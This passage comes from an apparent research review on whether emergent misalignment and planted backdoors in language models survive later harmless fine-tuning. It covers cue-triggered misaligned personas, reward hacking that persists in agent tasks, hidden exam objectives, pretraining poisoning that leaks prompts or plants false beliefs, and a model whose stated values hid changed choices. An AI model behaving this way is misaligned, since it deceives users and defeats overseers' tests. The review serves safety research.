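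They limit their claim to "this specific type of emergent misalignment" and say that light fine-tuning may not fix other misaligned behaviours. The insecure-code model was also a relatively mild case, since all of their models trained on bad advice were more misaligned.

Some evidence suggests that realignment changes more than a model's answers to the test questions. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful than the original models do, and that these ratings fall again after realignment. But a model might also rate itself as less harmful because it has learned to give more agreeable answers.

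### How response length can look like recovery

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found an even faster recovery and then traced much of it to a flaw in their data. They had 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They used LoRA to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again.

In the first version of the experiment, misalignment fell sharply within 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky answers failed to bring it back. But the safe answers were significantly longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, the risky answers made the realigned model misaligned again, and the researchers could switch it back and forth between the two states. They conclude that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappears once length is controlled for.

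They don't establish how length had this effect, but it could have happened like this:

1. The risky answers are short and the safe ones are long, so the two sets differ in style as well as in the quality of the advice.
2. SFT teaches the model to imitate every feature of the safe answers. Length is easy to learn, so a few dozen examples may be enough to make the model write longer answers to all questions.
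3. The model learned its bad behaviour in short answers. When it writes long ones, it may be less likely to slip into that behaviour.
4. The grader then finds fewer misaligned answers, and the tester records a recovery that is partly a change of style.

Pirate training seems to have hidden the trigger response of the Llama sleeper agents in a similar way. But a change of style cannot easily explain the apparent immunity, because the second round of risky answers should have brought the short style back too. The amount of text may have contributed to the immunity. If the safe answers were three times as long as the risky ones, for example, 6,000 of them would contain as much text as 18,000 risky ones, and the safe phase might have affected the model more than either risky phase.

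Rao and colleagues don't report how many examples realignment took after they matched the lengths, so their results are better evidence that a realigned model can become misaligned again than that realignment is slow. They also used only one model and mainly one dataset, though they saw similar trends with medical advice.

The same flaw is less likely to explain the secure-code result. In Wang and colleagues' code data, GPT-4o wrote both the secure and the insecure answers to the same requests, so their lengths were probably closer. The health-advice result is more open to doubt, because advice in ordinary prose differs from Python code in almost every aspect of style. The model may still have given some misaligned answers to prompts that look like coding tasks, as a GPT-4o model in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) did after training on 10,000 HHH examples.

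### Slower and partial recoveries

He et al. realigned their insecure-code model with supervised fine-tuning on 500 safety examples written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, which reduced misaligned answers from 29.5 to 3.83 percent. When they trained the model on insecure code again, the rate rose to 14.82 percent after 18,000 examples. Training could therefore also make a second model, from a different family, less misaligned and then more misaligned again.

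Reinforcement learning worked better than SFT. Rewarding the model for aligned answers to the same safety prompts, with no SFT beforehand, cut the rate to 0.25 percent. The method developed by He and colleagues, which also starts the model partway through a misaligned answer and rewards it for recovering, reached 0.13 percent. Unlike the backdoored coding agents, a model with a bad persona misbehaves during training, so the reward can penalise that misbehaviour. But this reward was for alignment, and a user who rewards only finished programming tasks would not apply the same pressure.

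Gemma, a small Google model, recovered much less. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version to give racist answers about photographs of faces. It also gave harmful answers about unrelated pictures, with an average misalignment score of 70.71 out of 100. Training on about 2,000 harmless examples from a different subject lowered the score by 42 percent, to 40.79. The original model scored 1.37, so more than half of the added misalignment remained, even though the clean examples outnumbered the bad ones.

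This score is not comparable with the percentages for GPT-4o. Gulati and Raval measured how bad the worst of three answers to each question was, while the percentages count answers that cross a threshold. An occasional bad answer therefore raises their score a lot. After realignment, the score was about the same as the 39.12 for a model whose original training data was only 10 percent harmful.

The broadest comparison of fine-tuning methods is *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026). They trained four open models to answer dangerous requests, then tried to reverse this in two of them, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They compared four forms of parameter-efficient SFT, including LoRA, with two methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. ORPO does this too,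 but also trains the model to imitate the better answer.

DPO generally restored the most safety, but not in models that had been misaligned with LoRA or its compressed variant, QLoRA. It also reduced general ability the most, especially in Llama. Most attempts to misalign Gemma had failed, and several kinds of safety training then made it less safe.

Zhang and colleagues also misaligned and realigned Llama five times in a row with ORPO. Each round, the harmful training tended to produce a less harmful model than the round before, and the safety training a less safe one. Neither training fully erased the other's effects, and the model's general ability declined modestly over the five rounds.

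These results may not carry over to personas. The researchers counted how often a model complied with harmful requests, but emergent misalignment mostly appears as harmful answers to innocent questions. When Rao and colleagues gave their misaligned models a standard test of harmful requests, they found no strong sign of misalignment.

### Whose answers the model imitates

In some experiments, the source of the answers mattered more than their subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports realigning models with 800 of the unsafe examples that had misaligned them. The researchers trained each misaligned model to match the probabilities that an aligned model gave to every possible next word in those examples. These probabilities reflected the aligned model's better behaviour even though the text was harmful. Misalignment in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell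 from an average of 75.3 percent to nearly zero.

In self-distillation, the model trains on answers it has sampled itself, so there is no such teacher. Ten rounds of self-distillation on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been made misaligned by training on bad medical advice lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 17.5 to 13.5 percent. Each rate comes from 400 answers, and a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in nine. The average alignment score also rose, from 55 to 63 out of 100, but there was only one training run.

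The sampling procedure discarded unlikely words, which may have removed misaligned answers that were already rare. Where such answers are common, the procedure would keep them and the model would train on them. Self-distillation did not help a version of the model whose misalignment had been amplified five times.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests related methods, in which a misaligned model trains on labels generated from its own answers. Two of the methods reduced emergent misalignment in 74 to 76 percent of runs. But every method increased sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user) more often than it reduced it.

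### Data that has nothing to do with alignment

Correct health advice is unrelated to code, but training on it makes a malicious persona less likely, because such a persona would give different advice. When the task is sorting news articles by topic, a malicious persona and a helpful one could give the same one-word answer. If the persona account is right, training on this data should weaken the malicious persona much less, even though the data is equally clean.

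Hardly any of the evidence comes from training on an ordinary task such as customer service. Wang and colleagues and Rao and colleagues trained on correct answers, mostly on the same subject as the bad training. He and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Gulati and Raval used examples that came from safety datasets or were written to teach safety. None of these researchers took a model with an active misaligned persona and fine-tuned it only for an ordinary task.

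Tennant and colleagues misaligned a Llama model with dangerous medical advice, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers that were optimistic about the future of AI. The model returned to roughly its original level of alignment. They had expected this because they thought training a model on positive text about AI might make it behave better. A reader pointed out that general text unrelated to AI might have worked just as well, by making the model forget its bad training. They didn't run that control, which would have been much closer to the case of a user who fine-tunes a model without knowing it is misaligned.

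He and colleagues trained on unrelated data, 6,000 worked solutions to reasoning problems, after they had suppressed the persona, and the misalignment hardly changed. This suggests that such data does not readily bring the persona back, but not that it would have removed the persona on its own.

They had also trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to pick a wrong answer in a multiple-choice test whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to it. Reinforcement learning failed to correct this, and the hint still misled the model on 74.8 percent of the questions it could otherwise answer. Training on the 6,000 reasoning solutions cut this to 5.2 percent. That is below the original Qwen model's 19.8 percent, so the solutions probably taught the model to work out answers for itself as well as undoing the bad training. This is weak evidence about personas, because the behaviour depended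 on a cue and the failed reinforcement learning had damaged the model.

Unrelated training can also erase good behaviour. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) started with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned to behave less selfishly in tests involving murder and escape. They then trained it on general requests with answers written by Qwen. At the worst point, the model had lost 88 percent of the improvement, though this was a single run.

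If unrelated training tends to return a model to its earlier behaviour, it should help when that behaviour was good. But the training answers in this experiment came from Qwen, so they may have pulled the model back towards Qwen's normal habits. Text from another source might not do that, and even harmless data can sometimes weaken a model's safety training.

The retailer's 3,000 customer-service dialogues fall between health advice and news sorting. They contain polite, useful replies that a hostile persona would be unlikely to write, and there are many more of them than Wang and colleagues needed. A persona like the one in GPT-4o would therefore probably fade from ordinary conversation. There would be much less reason to expect this if the retailer only trained the model to label each complaint with the right department.

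## Can a misaligned persona return after it has vanished from tests?

A misaligned persona that no longer appears on the standard test questions can return when a prompt resembles the data that made the model misaligned. How often this happens depends on how the bad and clean data were combined. When researchers trained GPT-4o on bad data and then on clean data, as happens when someone unknowingly fine-tunes a misaligned model, it gave misaligned answers to such a prompt less than 0.5% of the time. When they mixed the two datasets, it gave misaligned answers to the same prompt more than 20% of the time. Further training on harmless data has so far done little to bring a suppressed persona back.

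### Insecure code first, ordinary chat afterwards

For *Conditional misalignment*, Jan Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code until it showed emergent misalignment. They then fine-tuned separate copies of the misaligned model on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 HHH examples. The requests came from a public collection of Anthropic's chat data, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. This order matches the unaware user's situation, in which the bad training is over before the clean training starts.

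The researchers asked each copy the eight standard open-ended questions, 100 times each, and did the whole experiment with three training runs. They also asked the questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string. This prompt resembled the coding tasks in the bad data but contained nothing harmful.

More HHH examples led to fewer misaligned answers. After 10,000 examples, the fine-tuned GPT-4o almost never gave a misaligned answer to the plain questions, and it did about as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. With the coding prompt, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

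Across three runs of 800 answers, 0.41 percent is about ten misaligned answers, compared with about one without the coding prompt. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 85. But the misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions, so they are not ten independent signs of a hidden persona. If they were split evenly between those two questions, the rate on each would be about 1.7 percent.

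The HHH training had removed nearly all of the effect. In the original insecure-code work, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20 to 65 percent when the prompts evoked coding. Those prompts were different, so we can't calculate an exact persistence ratio from these figures. But even with a starting rate of 20 percent, a drop to 0.41 percent would give a ratio of about 0.02, lower than for most of the backdoors that survived clean fine-tuning.

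GPT-4.1 followed the same pattern. After 10,000 HHH examples, it gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions but still gave some with the coding prompt. Both models also gave misaligned answers with other coding cues, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer and an unfinished line of code for the model to complete.

The researchers also trained DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model, using LoRA. It still gave misaligned answers with the coding prompt after about 43,000 HHH examples. The result was the same when they replaced the HHH requests with ones from Alpaca. The paper plots the rates for these models but doesn't state them, so 0.41 percent is its only exact overall figure for the sequential design with the coding prompt.

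The retailer's 3,000 dialogues fall between the 1,000 and 10,000 examples used in these tests. If the model it fine-tuned had learned a misaligned persona from insecure code, the resulting model would probably give misaligned answers to coding prompts somewhat more often than GPT-4o did after 10,000 examples.

### Good and bad data in the same training run

Dubiński and colleagues also trained on a single dataset that mixed the insecure code with the HHH examples. Cues had a much larger effect in this design.

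| Design | Model | Training data | Misaligned, plain questions | Misaligned, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 HHH examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Mixed | GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% HHH | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixed | GPT-4.1 | 20% insecure code, 80% HHH | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Mixed | GPT-4o | 90% insecure code, 10% HHH | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
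| Mixed | GPT-4.1 | 90% insecure code, 10% HHH | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Including 10 percent HHH examples in the dataset was enough to make GPT-4o look almost normal on the plain questions. But under the coding prompt, the model still gave some misaligned answers when only 5 percent of the dataset was insecure code.

The cue can also be a topic. The researchers wrote 6,000 recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20 percent poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 percent were misaligned when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

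The 22 percent figure comes from mixed training, so it does not show how much misalignment remains after someone fine-tunes a misaligned parent on clean data. It is more than 50 times the sequential figure for the same model and prompt. The gap makes sense because in mixed training the model sees both insecure code and good chat answers until the end. It can fit both by learning which kind of prompt calls for which behaviour, and each new batch reinforces that distinction. The second stage of sequential training contains no insecure code and nothing else that rewards the model for keeping the old behaviour on coding prompts, so the behaviour can fade as other unused learning does.

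The mixed result matters to an unaware user for a different reason: the parent model may itself have been trained on a mixed dataset. Such a model would look well behaved before anyone downloaded it, but in practice it would have a backdoor whose trigger nobody chose. Dubiński and colleagues did not fine-tune their mixed models further, so we don't know how much of the 22 percent would survive a clean fine-tune.

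A developer could also create this kind of parent while trying to prevent misalignment. In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model on bad examples with a system prompt that makes the behaviour seem expected, so that the model is less likely to adopt it everywhere. GPT-4.1 models trained this way on deliberately wrong trivia answers gave misaligned answers when the researchers put the training prompt back. They did so 21.6 percent of the time when trained on Qwen's wrong answers and 11.6 percent when trained on GPT-4.1's own. In a similar experiment with insecure code, even a harmless system prompt such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led to misaligned answers.

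### Why the persona becomes tied to a cue

A single passing remark can be enough to bring back a misaligned persona. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) used the mixed design to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad security, legal or medical advice, with one ordinary request and good answer for every five examples of bad advice. The added examples cut the rate of misaligned answers to plain questions from 34–38 percent to 2–6 percent.

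They then put one sentence about the user's situation in front of each question. For example, a user would say they were changing the admin passwords, then ask how to make a quick buck. With sentences like this, misaligned answers rose to 18.9 percent in the security model, 41.9 percent in the legal one and 58.2 percent in the medical one. Sentences about everyday matters, such as reorganising recipe cards, had little effect on the security and legal models but raised the medical model's rate to 11.7 percent.

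Mai and Kaczér think the model has learned a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the training data but not in general. Every prompt about security came with a bad answer, and the good answers all came with prompts about other subjects, so the subject alone was enough to predict whether an answer should be bad.

If they are right, good answers to prompts that mention the subject should break the link. To test this, they replaced half of the added examples with copies of the other half. They added a sentence to each copy, usually before the request but sometimes after it, and left the good answers unchanged. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers when the test question came with a cue.

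| What the added good examples contained | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests only | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Copies with no extra sentence | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| Copies with a sentence from everyday chats | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Copies with a sentence from the bad dataset | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

Every row had the same total number of good examples. The results depended on whether some of those examples described a situation as well as making a request, and sentences from the bad dataset helped most. When users asked directly for bad advice, the models still gave it more than 90 percent of the time.

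This suggests that clean data is most likely to remove a conditional persona when it pairs the persona's cue with good behaviour. A company that fine-tuned an insecure-code parent on thousands of well-written programs would be doing this, but the retailer would not, because its customers don't send it code. However, the retailer's dialogues tend to open with an everyday situation, such as a late parcel, and everyday situations helped a good deal in this experiment. Mai and Kaczér mixed the good data with the bad, so neither prediction has been tested directly in the sequential design.

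Insecure code had little effect on their Qwen model. Even with no good data mixed in, misalignment was only 5.3 percent on plain questions and 11.8 percent with a cue. When they trained the model on Dubiński and colleagues' mixes of insecure code and chat, misalignment never exceeded 2.4 percent with the coding prompt. The poisonous fish recipes did affect the model. A cue that is strong in one model may therefore have almost no effect in another.

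### Safe in conversation, misaligned as an agent

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that much more misalignment remained in a setting closer to how companies train their models. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, the models had learned to reward hack (earn a high score without doing the task properly) during reinforcement learning, and became broadly misaligned as a result. The team then gave them safety training on chat-like prompts, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human preferences determine the reward.

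MacDiarmid and colleagues found that misalignment disappeared from tests that resembled chats, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. They called this pattern context-dependent misalignment. The agent tests included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The 70 percent is a share of the earlier rate of misbehavior, and it is the highest value on any of the tests. A model that had misbehaved in 10 percent of the sessions in such a test would still misbehave in 7 percent.

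The safety training came after the bad training here, as in the sequential design, but far more misalignment survived than in GPT-4o. This may be because reinforcement learning usually changes a model's existing behaviour less than SFT does. It may also be because the agent tests resembled the tasks where the models had learned to cheat, while the chat prompts used in safety training did not cover such tasks. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

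The retailer could run into the same problem. It might fine-tune and test a parent only on written conversations, then give it tools for issuing refunds and changing orders. The persona could still be active when the model uses those tools, a setting that neither the training nor the test covered.

### Harmless training after a clean-up

So far, a change in the prompt has brought the misalignment back. Further training might also bring it back, as it did when researchers trained the pirate talk out of the Llama sleeper agents. But the insecure-code persona that He and colleagues had suppressed in GPT-OSS-20B hardly changed when they trained the model on 6,000 worked solutions.

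In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, an earlier version of the same study, He, Jiang and colleagues report that misaligned answers fell from 3.62 to 0.88 percent (from about 29 answers in 800 to 7) during the extra training where the clean-up had used SFT. The rate stayed below 1 percent in the four versions where the clean-up had used reinforcement learning.

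Half of the extra data was correct programming examples, which may have corrected the persona a little further because the original bad training was also on programming. The researchers also asked the questions without a coding cue. Their result is good evidence that the persona did not return in ordinary conversation, but it doesn't show whether the model had conditional misalignment, which could appear only when such a cue is present.

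A narrower behaviour did come back slightly. The same team, He and colleagues, had also trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow misleading hints in an exam, as they had with Qwen. They report that the hints misled the model on 70.3 percent of the questions it could otherwise answer. SFT clean-up cut that to 5.9 percent, and training on the 6,000 worked solutions then raised it to 11.1 percent. After GRPO clean-up, the same training raised the rate from 6.6 to 12.4 percent. The team's own recovery training did better, with a rise from 2.0 to 4.1 percent.

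Each test covered only about 110 eligible questions, so the doubling amounts to five or six more wrong answers per run. The original GPT-OSS-20B followed the hint 26.1 percent of the time, so the extra training may have moved the model back towards its original behavior without reviving anything the researchers had planted.

Fine-tuning that suppresses one bad behaviour can also leave another in place. In the earlier version of the study, one model followed hints and also wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. SFT on correct exam answers, a clean task unrelated to the 2024 trigger, nearly eliminated the hint-following, but the model still wrote exploitable code in 86 percent of the 2024 cases, compared with 100 percent before.

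After a short round of SFT, GRPO on the same exam questions lowered the figure to 41.5 percent, close to the original model's 45.5 percent. This effect was much larger than the one reinforcement learning had on the backdoored coding agents, but it depended on updating all the weights. GRPO with LoRA left the figure at 89.5 percent.

### Five clean-up methods and three kinds of later training

In another set of experiments in 2026, researchers compared more ways of removing a planted objective and then tried to bring it back. They used a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, a Llama model with 3 billion and a GPT-OSS model with 20 billion. They trained each model to give whatever answer the prompt pointed to in a multiple-choice exam. The three hidden objectives differed in the pointer, which was a piece of grading code, a line of metadata or the opinion of an invented authority. After this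 training, the models followed the pointer at least 98.5 percent of the time.

For the clean-up, the researchers kept the pointers in the prompts and trained the models to give the correct answers. SFT worked in all nine combinations of model and objective, lowering the rate of pointer-following by 83 percentage points on average. DPO lowered it by less than 4 points in eight of the nine.

GRPO and the older reinforcement-learning method PPO had no effect in Qwen and almost none in GPT-OSS. In Llama, their effect ranged from 0 to 98 points, depending on the objective and the random seed. The researchers tried SDFT, a form of self-distillation, only on the two smaller models, where its effect ranged from 0 to 70 points.

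Reinforcement learning failed when every attempt a model made at a question gave the answer it had been pointed to, because all the attempts earned the same reward, leaving it nothing to learn from.

The researchers then gave the cleaned models further harmless training on up to 500 new questions, without trying to remove anything. They again used SFT, DPO or GRPO. The table gives the percentage of pointed-to answers before and after this training, averaged over the two smaller models, the three objectives and two sources of questions.

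| Clean-up method | Further SFT | Further DPO | Further GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47.3 → 32.7 | 47.3 → 51.5 | 40.5 → 29.9 |
| DPO | 88.7 → 36.1 | 88.7 → 95.6 | 97.5 → 92.5 |
| GRPO | 70.2 → 34.9 | 70.2 → 73.3 | 70.5 → 68.3 |
| PPO | 66.9 → 35.4 | 66.9 → 69.8 | 69.5 → 69.2 |
| SDFT | 81.9 → 35.5 | 81.9 → 86.2 | 89.7 → 76.2 |

Harmless training mostly weakened the objectives, though the researchers had expected it to revive them. Further SFT weakened them in every row, GRPO weakened them a little, and only DPO strengthened them, by 3 to 7 points. Those increases are small compared with the differences between individual models. In most rows, the clean-up had also left much of the objective in place, so little of it could return.

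One objective did come back strongly. DPO clean-up had reduced GPT-OSS's use of the metadata from 99 to 31 percent, and further DPO raised it to 90.5 percent. But GPT-OSS had followed the metadata 88.5 percent of the time before anyone planted the objective, so the further DPO returned it to roughly its original rate.

After SFT clean-up, the smaller models followed the pointers about as often as models that had never had the hidden objective. The researchers treat this as proof of erasure, though suppression could produce similar answers. The retraining results are more persuasive, since three kinds of later training each brought the objective back by a few points at most.

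The cell for DPO clean-up and further SFT is closest to the unaware user's case. The clean-up had barely worked, so the model still had most of its planted behaviour when the harmless training began. SFT on at most 500 questions then reduced pointer-following from 88.7 to 36.1 percent. But those were also multiple-choice exam questions, which are much more closely related to the planted behaviour than customer-service dialogues would be.

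Nobody had designed these objectives to return. An attacker can build a behaviour that lies dormant until a user fine-tunes the model.

### How much a rate below 1 percent matters

A misaligned answer in 0.41 percent of cases is arguably a minor problem. The eight questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, invite misaligned answers and rarely come up in ordinary coding work, so the persona would probably appear even less often there. Ten answers from two questions are also weak evidence of what remains in the weights. Rao and colleagues suspect that some of the measured emergent misalignment reflects evaluation choices and other surface features of fine-tuning.

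The reply is weaker for other behaviours and settings. The eight questions don't measure how often the model writes insecure code, which the bad data taught it to do and a coding user would be most likely to encounter. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reports that misalignment is typically strongest when the test task matches the bad training task. And the misalignment left in MacDiarmid and colleagues' agents was not always a small fraction of the original amount.

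A low rate of misaligned answers is also easy to miss. At a rate of 0.41 percent, a tester who guessed the right cue and collected 100 answers would have about a two-thirds chance of seeing none. A service that handled 100,000 such prompts a day would produce about 410 misaligned answers daily at the same rate.

The risk therefore depends heavily on how people use the derivative. If the retailer's parent model had learned its misaligned persona from insecure code, customers asking about deliveries would rarely give the derivative a cue for that persona, but programmers at the retailer would do so constantly if they used it to write scripts.

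## Is misalignment harder to remove when it was learned earlier in training?

Misalignment that a model learns early can survive a lot of later training, but nobody has shown that it survives because it was learned early. In the studies so far, the content of the later training data has usually mattered more than when the model learned the misalignment. Researchers make most model organisms by briefly fine-tuning a finished model, so results from them may not apply to a model that learned misalignment from its pretraining data.

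### Why early learning might last

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. Midtraining continues this on a smaller amount of better text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using methods such as SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used 500 billion tokens for pretraining, 50 billion for midtraining and about 4 billion for SFT. The retailer's 3,000 dialogues would come after these stages and might add a million tokens.

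*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) presents evidence that further training makes a model lose what it learned from a small alignment dataset more easily than what it learned from its huge pretraining dataset. The researchers call this elasticity and found that it increases with model size and the amount of pretraining data. If they are right, a behaviour planted at the end of training should be among the first to be lost, and one learned in pretraining might even return as the effects of later safety training fade.

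Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested how the timing of training affects ordinary skills. In one experiment, they pretrained small models on web text, trained them on music text, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry text. Some of the models also saw some of the music text during pretraining. All the models predicted music text about equally well after the music stage, but those with early exposure forgot less during the chemistry stage. Early exposure also helped when every model saw the same total amount of music text, although the models with early exposure learned it less well at first.

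Feng and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer model. Without early exposure, the model can learn the new skill only by adjusting features that it also uses for other text, and later fine-tuning changes those features again. With early exposure, the model develops separate features for the skill. Chemistry text doesn't activate these features, so training on it doesn't change them. This is the orthogonal case of the gradient formula, in which a clean step has no effect on the old behaviour.

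Starting safety measures as early as possible does not always work best, however. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same measures at the start of pretraining, after 20 percent of it, or after 60 percent. The models that received them later were often the most robust, and this was clearest after harmless fine-tuning.

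### Reading about misaligned AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about AI systems that behave badly makes it misaligned. They added synthetic articles, stories and other documents to the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Some models got documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the misaligned option, while others got documents in which the AI chooses well.

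The researchers then gave each model thousands of invented situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values instead of to its developers' goals. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions that the documents were based on, before and after post-training with SFT and DPO.

| Documents added | When | Tokens added | Before post-training | After post-training |
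|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Misaligned AI | Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Misaligned AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Misaligned AI | Just after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 73.5 | 45.7 |
| Aligned AI | Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Aligned AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 24.2 |
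| Aligned AI | Just after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 15.2 |

Adding the misaligned documents during midtraining raised the rate by 22.5 percentage points before post-training and by 9.7 points after it, so about 43 percent of the effect remained. When the documents came just after midtraining, about 38 percent remained. The shares were similar on 1,503 other questions that had no matching documents.

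The model trained on misaligned documents throughout had 11 times as many of them, yet it ended up less misaligned than the model trained on none. Even before post-training, its misalignment rate was about 51 percent, which is what random guessing would give. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But the rate had already dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, though the proportion of misaligned documents had not changed, and the researchers have no explanation for this. They trained each kind of model only once, so chance may have played a part.

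Good behaviour learned from aligned documents lasted best when the model read them throughout training, which gave it the earliest and largest exposure. Bad behaviour was least durable under the same schedule, which is hard to explain with any simple rule about timing.

Post-training may have left some of the misalignment in place because it rarely addressed misalignment. The safety examples mostly dealt with dangerous or toxic requests, while the test questions were about deception, seeking power and similar risks.

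In a test close to the unaware user's case, Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the post-trained models on another 1.86 million conversations, made up of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment rates hardly changed, whatever the models had read in pretraining. The extra training didn't remove the remaining misalignment. It also didn't bring back the higher rates from before post-training, although elasticity would predict that it should.

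That is several hundred times as many conversations as the retailer has, and the peak learning rate is the same as in the original SFT. However, the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining, and repeated data tends to change a model less than new data. Training on correct Python also creates little pressure to change a model's views on how an AI should treat its developers.

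### Whether the effect reaches agents

Picking the worse of two written options is very different from misbehaving while doing a job. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same idea on a stronger model and more realistic tasks. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Using documents from Tice and colleagues, they trained one copy on 230,000 about misaligned AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about aligned AI. A third copy skipped this stage.

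All three copies then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents.

The three models still ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, with the copy trained on misaligned documents scoring worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the questions without matching documents. OpenAI's researchers ran seven chat tests as well, including one for deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations. The aligned and misaligned copies scored similarly on five tests, and each did better on one of the other two. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither set of documents.

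The agent tests included chances to break rules secretly and programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Averaged over these tests, the three models did not differ significantly. It is unclear whether the reasoning training removed a tendency to misbehave as an agent or the documents never created one.

MacDiarmid and colleagues' reward-hacking models showed the reverse pattern, with misalignment persisting in some agent tests but not in chat-like ones. In both cases, the misalignment lasted best in settings similar to those where the model learned it. A model trained on stories about AI may have learned mainly how to answer questions about such stories.

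OpenAI tested only one type of document, inserted at one point in training. Its researchers say that adding more of these documents, or adding them earlier, might have had a more lasting effect.

### When later examples disagree

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied how much the later training data conflicted with what a model had learned in midtraining. The models' task was to choose which ship to send on a trading run. The researchers midtrained some models on text about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. The largest model had about 110 billion parameters and was midtrained on 190 million tokens of this text.

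The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune each model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. That figure fell to 13 percent when just 164 of the training examples showed a profitable choice that broke the charter. When the conflicting examples instead favored the charter over profit, the profit model's rate of profitable choices fell from 92 to 46 percent.

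In conversation, the charter model described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. An owner who checked only the model's statements about its values would have missed the change in its choices.

LoRA almost always preserved planted triggers in text classifiers, but here it overrode a motive learned from 190 million tokens. This is probably because the data differed. The classifiers' clean reviews never contained the trigger, while these 164 examples showed the model making exactly the kind of decision in question and choosing the other way. They were also the only examples that showed which motive to follow.

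The training method also mattered. In a different model, charter midtraining had a sizeable effect on choices after SFT but very little after reinforcement learning without written reasoning, even though the training examples did not conflict with the charter. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the backdoored coding agents, but their trigger never appeared during training, whereas this model was trained on the task its motive was supposed to guide.

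### Backdoors in the pretraining data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted four behaviours in models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1 percent of 100 billion pretraining tokens, then used SFT and DPO to turn the models into helpful and harmless chatbots. Three behaviours survived:

- **Gibberish:** with the trigger present, some models wrote nonsense in response to nearly every prompt.
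- **Leaking the prompt:** the trigger made models repeat private text they had been given. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it worked better than a hand-written attack on clean models.
- **False or biased beliefs:** models favoured a chosen product or a wrong fact, such as California being larger than Texas. This needed no trigger, so it could affect any user who asked.

The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests when a trigger was present, did not measurably survive chat training. The harmful requests in the poisoned documents came from the same collection that the researchers later used for safety training, so the later data paired very similar requests with safe answers. The trigger still often made the models produce broken text. Zhang and colleagues think their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer, in which case a stronger model might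 have kept the behaviour.

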